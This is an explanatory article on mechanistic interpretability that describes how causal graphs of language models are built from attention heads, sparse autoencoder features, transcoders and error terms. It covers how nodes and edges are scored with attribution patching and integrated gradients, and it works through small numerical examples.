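# Causal graphs of neural networks that mix components, dictionary features and error terms

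## What the graphs are made of

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. They commonly present their findings as a causal graph, often called a circuit. Its nodes stand for parts of the network's computation, and its arrows show which parts affect which others when the network does a particular task, such as choosing the right form of a verb. A node can be a whole layer, a single number inside a layer, or a learned feature, which is a pattern that a second model has learned to pick out. A mixed graph combines nodes of different kinds. The best-known ones combine learned features with error terms, which represent whatever part of the network's activity the features miss.

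### Layers that add to a running vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that later work on circuits relies on heavily. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds its result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, for each possible next token, and a last step converts the scores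 into probabilities.

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Elhage and colleagues showed that the layer's output is the sum of the heads' separate outputs, so a researcher can record or replace each head's output individually. Heads move information between tokens by reading from the stream at one token and writing to it at another. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It maps the stream vector to a longer list of numbers, called neurons (typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions), applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to the stream's dimensions.

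Attention heads, attention layers and MLP layers are the network's components, the parts its architecture defines. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 234 components and 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, or about a thousand neurons per component. Graphs of the same network can therefore differ widely in grain, meaning how finely they divide the network into variables.

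The individual coordinates of the residual stream are a poor choice of node because its axes have no special status. Every layer reads from and writes to the stream linearly, so one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. If the stream holds anything meaningful, one should look for it in directions that need not line up with the axes, and finding those directions takes work.

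### One part, several jobs

Components are the obvious nodes to start with because nobody has to discover them, but most seem to do several unrelated things. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined the ten learned features that each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, contributed to most. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have at least two functions. The researchers judged this by eye and acknowledge that they may have missed some single-purpose heads.

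The researchers checked one case without using features. The features of head 10.2 had suggested that it performs two unusual tasks, copying digits from earlier in the text and completing web addresses. To test this, the researchers built a small dataset for each task and removed the heads in that layer one at a time. Removing 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

Neurons have the same problem, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. Some of these directions must overlap, so a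 readout along one picks up a little of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) calls this interference and explains that a nonlinear readout can suppress it as long as few concepts are present at once.

Ordinary language-model training can favor polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy calculation with a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the right token for A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7.

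### Rewriting an activation as features plus error

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to find the directions from the outside. It is a separate small model that a researcher trains on recorded activations from one place in the network. It rewrites an activation x as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a unit vector, and fᵢ(x) is a non-negative number giving the strength of feature i on this input. The vector b is a constant bias. In the simplest design, the encoder computes each strength as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus an offset, and replaces any negative result with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large strengths, so that most features are at zero on any given input. Some designs instead keep only the k largest strengths. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions. *Sparse Feature Circuits*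 (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used 64 features per dimension for the small open model Pythia-70M. The encoder can recover this many strengths from so few coordinates only because nearly all the strengths are zero.

The last term, ε(x), is the error term. It is the true activation minus the SAE's reconstruction, so the equation holds exactly however bad the SAE is. It has no learned parameters of its own. It has as many dimensions as x and changes from input to input.

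How much the error term matters depends on the layer. Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention output of GPT-2 Small with the SAE's reconstruction, one layer at a time, and measured how well the model still predicted text. On a scale where the intact model scores 100% and a model with that layer's attention output zeroed out scores 0%, the scores for the twelve layers ranged from 76% to 99%. The error evidently contains a good part of what some layers contribute.

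A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its error is the difference between the true output and the prediction.

Unlike heads, features are not known to be parts of the network. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature can have a good description in words without being one the network uses, and that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports on two SAEs for the same MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random seed. About 4.4% of the features closely matched a single neuron, and these made up 19.2% of all feature activity. Of these neuron-like features, 83.4% turned up again in the second SAE, compared with 1.2% of the rest. If that pattern holds elsewhere, many feature nodes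 depend at least as much on the particular SAE training run as on the network.

### Setting a value by hand

A causal graph of such parts is meant to show what would happen if some of them were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each. In the grill model, the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how cooked the meat gets equals the flame times whether there is meat on the grill (1 if there is, 0 if not). An intervention overrides one variable's equation and leaves the others in force. If the gas is at 3 and someone forces the flame to 1 by other means, the meat comes out rare because its equation still applies. The gas level stays at 3 because changes pass only from causes to effects.

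A neural network fits this scheme unusually well. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats each activation as a variable whose equation is the computation that produces it, and an intervention as replacing that equation with a constant. Researchers can do this exactly and as often as they like in a network, whereas it is mostly a thought experiment for brains or economies.

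Features complicate this because each one spreads over many neurons and shares them with other features, so overwriting a neuron disturbs every feature that uses it. Geiger and colleagues had to extend the theory to allow edits that change one feature and leave the others alone. They identify the classes of edits that behave like ordinary interventions on a new set of variables. Whether the edits behind a mixed graph belong to such a class depends on the graph.

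Verb agreement is the standard test case. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, took 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures and swapped the subject between singular and plural. Then they went back to the original prompt, set one neuron to the value it would have had after the swap, and measured how far the model's preference between verb forms moved. (They tried attention heads as well, and got no consistent picture.)

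Marks and colleagues adopted the design, and a pair of their inputs will do for definitions. The clean input is "The teacher" and the patch input is "The teachers". The metric, the single number that stands for the behaviour, is

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

which should be negative on the clean input and positive on the patch input. Let a be any node, say a neuron. Run the model on "The teachers" and note the value of a. Then run it on "The teacher" with a set to the noted value, and let everything downstream recompute. The indirect effect of a is the resulting change in the metric:

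IE(a) = m(clean, with a set to its patch value) − m(clean)

Suppose m is −3 on "The teacher", +4 on "The teachers", and −2 on "The teacher" with the neuron's value from "The teachers" swapped in. The neuron's indirect effect is 1. The total effect of changing the whole input is 7.

The choice of metric affects whether the effects of different nodes add up. Finlayson and colleagues used the ratio of the two probabilities, where Marks and colleagues use the difference of their logs. When subject and verb were adjacent, swapping the subject multiplied the ratio in GPT-2 models by between 1,000 and 5,000 on average. A thousandfold change in the ratio is a change of about 6.9 in the log difference. If two nodes each multiply the ratio by ten, their effects add in the log difference but not in the ratio.

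When there is no natural second input, one can ablate the node by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. Ablation measures what the node's presence contributes, which is slightly different from what a comparison with a second input measures. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, removed "plural" features from plural subject nouns in Pythia-70M, and the model switched to singular verbs. The corresponding "singular" features affected the verb less, and results were similar in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They interpret this to mean that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the absence of a mark. If so, the network represents some information about singular nouns by features being at zero, and there is no node to ablate for it. They also found that some of the features active on plural nouns in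 Pythia-70M have no effect on the verb, so a feature can be active and aptly named and still not belong in the graph.

### From heads to features

Until about 2023, the nodes in most language model circuits were heads and layers. A well-known circuit, described by Kevin Wang and colleagues, explains how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John handed some milk to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name. The circuit also uses a "positional signal" about the repeated name, but Wang and colleagues couldn't determine what the signal was by analyzing heads.

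Kissane and colleagues ablated features in one of the relevant attention layers and found three that mattered. All three seemed to represent whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". They tested this without the SAE by swapping in attention outputs from other prompts. Outputs from prompts with different names and extra filler text, but the same order around "and", preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name. Outputs from prompts that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and" preserved 43%. The head-level graph included the right heads but omitted the name's position relative to "and", which explained their behavior.

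From 2024 on, graphs with features as nodes became common, chiefly the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues and the attribution graphs of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). These graphs include error terms because a model that runs on reconstructions alone behaves differently from the original and performs worse. Ameisen and colleagues note that the errors can compound from layer to layer. Adding the errors back restores the original outputs exactly, so the graph describes the original model, but it then contains nodes that nobody has interpreted. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits of MLP neurons, which have no error terms, can perform as well as SAE circuits at the same sparsity.

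### An example with two numbers

A small example shows what splitting an activation into feature and error does. The activation has two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), and the dictionary has a single feature. This feature points along (1, 0), its strength is max(0, x₁ − 1), and there is no bias. The activation is (1, 0) on the clean input and (4, 2) on the patch input.

| Input | Activation | Feature strength | Reconstruction | Error |
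|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Patched | (4, 2) | 3 | (3, 0) | (1, 2) |

On the clean input the feature is off, so the error is the entire activation. On the patched input the error is (1, 2). The 1 is part of a quantity the feature represents, and it is left in the error only because the encoder subtracts 1 before it outputs the feature's strength. The 2 is there because the dictionary has no direction for the second axis. The activation changes by (3, 2) between the two inputs, of which the feature accounts for (3, 0) and the error for (0, 2).

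Anyone who wants to rely on a graph with both kinds of node needs to know whether its variables form one causal model and whether their scores can be compared. The encoder computes the feature's strength from x, and the error is the remainder of the same x, so it isn't obvious that each can be set to any value regardless of the other (the condition of independent fixability). The scores may not be comparable because the feature's indirect effect comes from changing one number, while the error's comes from changing a whole vector, which has two numbers in this example and hundreds or thousands in a real model. An error node might outscore every feature in its layer for that reason alone.

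## Building a graph from sparse autoencoders

Marks and colleagues developed a procedure that many later feature graphs follow or adapt. It takes a trained model, a set of SAEs for that model, a dataset and a metric, and produces a graph of the features and error terms with the largest effects on the metric. Researchers therefore don't have to guess in advance which features the model uses. Marks and colleagues applied the procedure to Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and Gemma-2-2B, which has 26.

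### Where the autoencoders go

The researchers trained 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features. One covers the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Each layer has three more, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the layer. For Gemma-2-2B they used the 16,384-feature versions from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. The collection's embedding SAE was still experimental, so they left it out and used three SAEs per layer, 78 in all.

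The SAEs don't sit in quite the same places in the two models. In Pythia-70M, the attention SAE reads the vector that the attention layer adds to the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B it reads the heads' results one step earlier, before the matrix that maps them into the stream. There is something to be said for both positions. Before the matrix, each head's result has its own coordinates, so one can read off which heads a feature draws on. After the matrix, attention features are directions in the same space as residual stream features, and one can compare them directly. The position also determines what the error is. An attention error in Gemma-2-2B is a leftover of the heads' results and still has to pass through the matrix, while in Pythia-70M it goes straight into the stream. (Gemma's MLP SAEs read the MLP output after a normalization step that this model applies to it.)

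Gemma Scope offers several SAEs for each location in the model, which differ mainly in how many features are active on a typical token. Marks and colleagues used the SAEs with closest to 100 active features. A different choice would have changed how much of the activation was assigned to features and how much to error, since an SAE that can use more features at once usually leaves a smaller error.

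The Pythia SAEs leave between 1% and 17% of the variance of their activations unexplained. Leaving out the error by replacing one layer's attention output with its reconstruction raises the model's prediction loss by at most 0.05, but doing the same to the residual stream after a single layer raises it by 0.24 to 0.58. This makes sense because later layers get all their information about the text from the residual stream, and an attention output is only one addition to it.

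### Turning features and errors into nodes

At each place with an SAE, the procedure computes the feature strengths and the error, then replaces the activation with the reconstruction plus the error. This sum equals the original activation, so the model's output does not change. The strengths and the error are now steps in the computation, so software can calculate gradients for them, with some special handling of the error. Each feature becomes a node at every token position, and so does each SAE's error. A six-token sentence in Pythia-70M gives about 3.7 million feature nodes and 114 error nodes.

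### Scoring the nodes

A node's score is its indirect effect, which takes one run of the model per node to measure exactly. Nearly all the features are off on both inputs and need no run, but thousands remain. In the feature graphs of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which use SAEs on the residual stream only, between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example differ between the two inputs. With hundreds of examples, exact measurement takes millions of runs.

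Attribution patching is the cheap substitute. It uses the gradient ∇ₐm, the rate at which the metric m changes when the node's value a changes slightly, and assumes that this rate holds all the way to the patch value:

IE_atp(a) = ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean), with the gradient taken at a_clean

The score for a feature is the product of two numbers, while the score for an error term is a dot product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the results into a single number. Two forward passes give the clean and patch values of every node, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so three passes are enough to score the whole graph.

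The estimate fails when the metric doesn't change at a steady rate between the clean and patch inputs. In the two-number example, the feature's strength f is 0 on the clean input and 3 on the patch input. If the metric is max(0, f − 1), the feature's exact effect is 2. But the metric is flat around f = 0, so attribution patching gives the feature a score of 0.

Integrated gradients repair this by sampling the gradient at several points on the way from the clean value to the patch value. Marks and colleagues use ten:

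IE_ig(a) = (1/10) Σₖ ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean), with the gradient taken at a_clean + (k/10)(a_patch − a_clean), for k = 1, …, 10

In the example, the ten points are 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3. The gradient is 0 at the three points below 1, and it is 1 at the other seven. This gives a score of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, close to the true value of 2.

Marks and colleagues compared the estimates from attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact effects on 30 sentences. Attribution patching worked well for most features and error terms, but it underestimated effects in the layer-0 MLP and in the residual stream of the early layers. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, so they chose this method for their main experiments.

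Integrated gradients takes more computing time than attribution patching. To score a node, it moves that node's value gradually and recomputes everything downstream, so nodes that feed into one another can't share a pass. The number of passes therefore grows with the number of sample points times the number of successive stages in the network. Pythia-70M has 13 stages. The embeddings are one, and each layer adds two, first the attention and MLP outputs, which this model computes in parallel, and then the residual stream. With ten points per stage, the method needs about 130 backward passes, while attribution patching needs one. Other versions of integrated gradients move the input embeddings gradually and record the gradients at all nodes along the way. They can score every node at once, but each node's gradient then comes from a network in which everything else is changing too. *Language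 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* explains the differences.

The reason attribution patching struggles with the early residual stream is fairly well understood. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) cites an explanation by Neel Nanda, one of the originators of the method. The vectors in the stream are large, and each layer rescales the stream before using it, so the effect of a big replacement is far from proportional to that of a small one. Straight-line estimates are also unstable at the first MLP in GPT-2 Small, which works as a sort of extension of the embedding. The estimates can be far worse in larger models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, they had a correlation of only 0.006 with the exact effects, which makes them useless in that case.

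Their own method, RelP, had a correlation of 0.956 on the same test. It changes only the backward pass, where it treats several sources of nonlinearity as constants: the divisor in the rescaling step, the attention weights, and the factor by which the activation function scales each neuron. It takes as much computation as attribution patching, and on Pythia-70M's features its graphs were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients. However, when *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated the agreement task on Llama 3.1 8B, RelP slightly improved the results for SAEs on MLP outputs but not for those on the residual stream. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction and also describes Guided-AP, which measures a few nodes exactly and uses them to learn a correction for the other estimates.

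### Dropping nodes and scoring edges

The procedure averages each node's score over the dataset and keeps the node if the absolute value of the average exceeds a threshold. Nodes that push the model toward the wrong verb can therefore stay in the graph. Marks and colleagues picked the thresholds by hand to keep the displayed graphs small enough to label. The thresholds for the agreement graphs ranged from 0.073 to 0.5, in units of the metric, so one graph might omit a node that another includes, even if the node had the same effect in both.

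Edges come next. Consider an upstream node u and a downstream node d. The weight of the edge between them answers a narrow question: if u took its patch value and every node between u and d kept its clean value, how much would the resulting change in d move the metric? The estimate is a product of three factors:

weight(u → d) = ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u_patch − u_clean), where ∇_u d holds the intermediate nodes constant

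Suppose u rises by 3 between the clean and the patch input. Each unit of u adds 0.5 to d directly and another 0.4 through an intermediate node w, and each unit of d adds 2 to the metric. With w held constant, the weight of the edge u → d is 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. If w could vary, the weight would be 5.4, and the graph would include the route through w twice, once in this edge and once as the edges u → w and w → d.

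In the 2024 version of their paper, Marks and colleagues used a different method for edges from one layer's residual stream to the next. They took the total effect and subtracted the part that ran through each intermediate node. This works in Pythia-70M, where attention and MLP layers run in parallel. In a model where attention feeds the MLP, this method would subtract the effect through both of them twice. Holding the intermediate nodes constant avoids this double subtraction.

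Counting only direct effects also seems to give better edges. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested this on graphs of MLP neurons, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and up to 500,000 possible edges per example. Edges chosen by their direct effects preserved more of the model's performance than the same number chosen by total effects.

Holding intermediate nodes constant prevents edges from skipping layers. The features and error of the residual stream after a layer together contain everything the later layers receive, so fixing them blocks any effect of earlier nodes on later ones. If the model computes in layer 0 that the subject is plural but doesn't use this until layer 5, the graph needs at least one node for it in every layer in between. This makes the graphs larger, because some nodes only represent information being carried to a later layer.

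Error nodes have incoming edges, as features do, because anything upstream that changes the activation can also change the reconstruction error. In the two-number example, an upstream node that changes the activation along the second axis changes only the error, because the dictionary has no direction along that axis. A change along the first axis changes the error while x₁ is below 1 and the feature is off. Above 1, the reconstruction changes by the same amount as x₁, so the error stays the same.

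The difficulty is that the downstream node is now a vector. The factor ∇_u d becomes a table of gradients with one row for each coordinate of the error, 512 in Pythia-70M, and filling it in directly would take 512 backward passes. But the edge weight needs only the part of the error's change that affects the metric. So the procedure first computes the gradient of the metric with respect to the error, g = ∇_ε m, and freezes it. It then forms the dot product g · ε, which is a single number, and computes the gradient of that number with respect to u:

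weight(u → ε) = ∇_u(g · ε) · (u_patch − u_clean)

Two backward passes are enough, but the weight of an edge into an error term doesn't show what the error contains. If an upstream node changes the error greatly, but only in directions to which the metric is insensitive, the weight is zero. The edge formula also takes gradients only at the clean values, so edge weights still have the weakness that led the researchers to use integrated gradients for the nodes.

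### Paired inputs or single ones, and what to do with positions

The method so far assumes a clean input and a patch input that differ in one respect, which isolates what the researcher cares about. Swapping "teacher" for "teachers" keeps the sentence's topic and structure the same, and a feature with the same strength on both inputs gets a score of exactly zero. A feature that recognizes relative clauses will therefore be missing from the graph if it is equally strong after singular and plural subjects, even if the model depends heavily on it.

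To build pairs, someone must also know in advance what to vary. When an input has no natural partner, Marks and colleagues set the patch value to zero in both formulas. They did this for a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies, and for thousands of behaviors found automatically by clustering passages of text. The metric in these cases is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, so a positive score means that removing the node makes the correct answer less likely.

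Zero is an ordinary value for a feature node, since most features are off most of the time. But an error node is hardly ever zero in a normal run, and setting it to zero replaces the activation at that token with the SAE's reconstruction. An error node's score under zero ablation therefore estimates the damage done by one imperfect reconstruction.

Whether a feature gets a separate node at each token position depends on the text. In sentences built from a template, each position has a fixed role, so it makes sense to treat a feature at the subject and the same feature at the verb as two nodes. The graph can then show information moving from one word to another. In ordinary text, positions have no fixed role, so the procedure sums a feature's effects over all positions before averaging over examples, and each feature appears once. This works on any text but loses the location, and a feature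 that helps at one position and hurts at another may score near zero.

### Agreement across a relative clause

The best-studied of these graphs is for sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees", which should continue with "has", and "The girls that the teacher sees", which should continue with "have". The model has to match the verb to "girl" or "girls" and ignore "teacher", which is closer. Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep the graph small enough to label by hand. The graph for Pythia-70M has 86 nodes, made up of 69 features and 17 error terms, and accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.

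The nodes fall at three words. Marks and colleagues name each error node in their conference slides, so one can see exactly where the unexplained parts lie (layers count from 0):

| Word | Apparent role of the features | Features | Errors | Where the errors are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ("girls") | Detect whether the noun is singular or plural | 48 | 8 | Embedding; MLP 0, 1 and 4; residual stream 0 to 3 |
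| "that" | Detect the start of the clause | 5 | 4 | Attention 2; MLP 3; residual stream 2 and 3 |
| Last word ("sees") | Detect the end of the clause and promote a verb form | 16 | 5 | Attention 4 and 5; MLP 5; residual stream 4 and 5 |

At the subject, the early features are about particular words. The researchers' labels for them include "boys", "mothers" and "athletes". Later ones respond to plural nouns in general. Some of these promote matching verb forms straight away, whatever comes next, which is all the model needs when the verb directly follows the subject. When a clause intervenes, features at "that" register the relative pronoun. In layers 4 and 5, attention moves the subject's number to the last word of the clause, where features with labels such as "end of plural NPs, promotes plural verbs" act on the prediction. (An NP, or noun phrase, is a noun with everything that belongs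 to it, here including the clause.)

The "that" features show how a paired comparison works. The word is the same in both sentences, so a feature for relative pronouns can enter the graph only if it activates more or less strongly depending on the noun before it. Its presence in the graph suggests that it also carries some information about number, which isn't reflected in its label.

The researchers could not interpret the 17 error nodes directly, so they assigned them roles in the summary of the graph by location. An error at the subject is grouped with the number detectors because it is at the same word and in the same layers. It may well carry number, since its score comes from swapping singular for plural, but the graph contains no further detail. Almost half the nodes at "that" are errors, so the explanation of how the model recognizes the clause is the least complete part of the account.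 The 17 errors may also reflect fewer than 17 separate unknowns. At the subject, the residual stream has an error node after each of layers 0 to 3, and a single missing direction that persists in the stream would produce one each time.

The Gemma-2-2B graph has 223 feature and error nodes and explains about the same share of performance as the Pythia graph. It has the same two routes to the verb, one general and one through the clause boundary, but it also has features that track whether a noun phrase is singular or plural, which the Pythia graph lacks. One of these, in the residual stream after layer 12, is active throughout a phrase with a plural main noun but switches off on singular phrases inside it. The subject's number is therefore available at each word between the subject and the verb, and the model doesn't have to retrieve it from the subject at the end.

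The graphs for this task also resemble those for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", where a prepositional phrase separates subject and verb. In both models, the two graphs share over 85% of their features. This is mild evidence that the features aren't just an artifact of one template, although we would also expect this overlap if most of them detect grammatical number at the subject.

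### Larger models and fewer error nodes

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied the method to Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They studied prompts that demonstrate a task by example, such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". The original procedure needed changes to work on these prompts. The changes included using transcoders for the MLP layers. As a compromise on positions, they also gave each feature one node per type of token, such as "input", "arrow" or "output", and summed the effects within each type.

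The researchers also had to change the metric. When they scored only the last answer, many task-relevant features had large negative effects on the other examples in the prompt, perhaps because mechanisms for copying earlier text dominated the prediction of the last answer. They therefore scored every example pair except the first. The resulting graph linked features that detect a completed instance of the task to features that carry it out. The executing features do about 90% of their firing on the arrows, just before the answer. Disabling the detecting features also switched off the executing ones, and this tests the edge between them more directly than a gradient does.

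*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report, departs further from the original. Its first objection is that three SAEs per layer would mean 240 for an 80-layer Llama model, often with more parameters than the model itself. The project instead used four SAEs on the residual stream, about ten layers apart, on the grounds that the stream at any depth contains everything the later layers will use.

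It also objects to error nodes. A poor SAE leaves more of the activation in the error, but the error counts as one node however much it contains. If one judges graphs by how much performance they preserve with a given number of nodes, a worse SAE can therefore produce a graph that scores better. Marks and colleagues had noticed that better SAEs shift some of the total effect from errors to features, and suggested using this as a measure of SAE quality. Together, these observations show that one should look at the errors' share of the effect as well as the number of nodes. The Gemma 9B project left error nodes out entirely, and the damage was tolerable because there were only four reconstructions in the whole model.

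The project also replaced thresholds with a learned mask, a set of on-off switches for features that are trained together, because scoring nodes separately can miss features that back each other up. If the metric is min(1, a + b) and both a and b are 1, removing either one alone doesn't change the metric, so both get a score of 0 and a threshold drops them both. A search over combinations will keep one, since removing both lowers the metric. On all the tasks tested, the mask preserved more performance with fewer features than integrated gradients did. In a task about looking up names in a Python dictionary, integrated gradients recovered less than half of the performance.

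A mask can select features that are able to do the task but that the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, the researchers removed the chosen features from the full model, and its performance on subject-verb agreement fell to chance. The dictionary graph suggested that Gemma treats a name as being in the dictionary if the name has occurred before, even if it wasn't a key. To test this, they wrote a dictionary with the names as values and asked for one of them as a key. Python would report an error, but Gemma gave 66% probability to the start of a number and 8% to the error message.

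Because the sparser design leaves ten layers between SAEs, its graph can show which features the model needs at each of four depths, but not which attention or MLP layers computed them. The design also works poorly when the model just has to remember something. When the task is to complete a sentence with the right name, every name needs a feature at each SAE to get through, so the graph fills up with features for names. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) instead keeps the fine-grained features and reduces computation by using sparse regression to look for dependencies among them, because intervening on so many features would take too much compute.

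## Building a graph from a replacement model

Many edges in an SAE graph run through an MLP layer, and the effect of one feature on an MLP layer depends on everything else in the layer's input. An edge weight measured on one prompt may therefore not hold on the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates another feature after the MLP. A measurement on one prompt leaves open whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, and whether Polish ones always do. Their solution is to replace the MLP layer with a transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream along one fixed vector and writes to it along another. If two features are at the same token, the earlier one directly adds

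(strength of the earlier feature) × (its write vector · the later feature's read vector)

to the later one's input. Only the strength depends on the prompt.

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a procedure based on this idea. They replace every MLP layer with transcoder features, correct the copy so that it reproduces the model exactly on one prompt, and draw the copy's computation as an attribution graph.

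### Replacing the MLP layers

The procedure normally uses a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Let x_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ, y_ℓ the output of the MLP there, and a_ℓ the list of feature strengths. Then

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

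The encoder matrix E_ℓ holds one read vector for each feature, and the decoder matrix D_{k→ℓ} holds the vectors that the features of layer k write at layer ℓ. JumpReLU keeps a number if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training is similar to that of an SAE, with the squared difference between y_ℓ and its reconstruction ŷ_ℓ summed over all layers.

Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of about 21.7%.

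Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because each feature can write to many layers. Models often carry a concept forward by amplifying it in one layer after another, and single-layer transcoders need a new feature for it each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from single-layer transcoders contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in layer 1. However, the single-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph doesn't show. If the model works that way, the cross-layer transcoder hides part of the mechanism.

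### Making the copy exact on one prompt

When it ran on reconstructions alone, the best copy of the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. (The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.) The researchers therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study.

They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which say how strongly each head attends to each token, and the divisors with which it rescales the residual stream. The copy uses these recorded values instead of computing its own. At every layer and token position, they also record the error

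ε_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ

and add it to the copy's reconstruction. Both models start from the same token vectors. If they agree up to some layer, the copy's features there have the same strengths as in the recording, so ŷ_ℓ + ε_ℓ equals y_ℓ and they still agree after it. By repeating this argument for each layer, one can see that the copy matches the original all the way to the output.

As with an SAE and its error term, the match holds no matter how bad the transcoder is, so it is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

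### Why the incoming edges add up

With the attention patterns and divisors fixed, the only nonlinear step left in the copy is the one that turns a feature's input into its strength. Everything between two features is linear. The weight of an edge from feature s to a later feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ (J_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}) · e_t

Here a_s is the strength of s, d_{s,ℓ} is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the vector along which t reads. The sum runs from s's layer to the last layer before t. The matrix J_ℓ carries a vector from layer ℓ at the source's token to the place where t reads, adding up all the routes between them. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by a recorded attention weight and a fixed matrix.

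The formula for an edge from an error ε is A(ε → t) = (J ε) · e_t. It has no strength factor because the recorded vector already has its full size. The formula for a token embedding is the same, with the embedding in place of ε.

To see why the edges add up, recall that the residual stream is a sum of the token embedding and the outputs of earlier layers. In the copy, each MLP output is a sum of feature contributions and an error, and each attention output is a fixed linear function of earlier stream vectors. The vector that t reads is therefore a sum with one term per embedding, feature and error. Taking the dot product of each term with e_t gives the edge weights, so apart from any constant biases

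input to t = Σ_s A(s → t)

In a small example, the stream has two coordinates, and a feature t reads along (2, 1) with a threshold of 0.5. All the nodes are at the same token.

| Source | What it adds to the stream | Edge to t |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| Feature p, strength 3, writes along (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 6 |
| Feature q, strength 2, writes along (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) | −2 |
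| Error | (0.5, 1) | 2 |
| Total | (2, 3) | 7 |

The dot product of (2, 3) with (2, 1) is 7, the same as the sum of the edges. Since this is above the threshold, t has strength 7.

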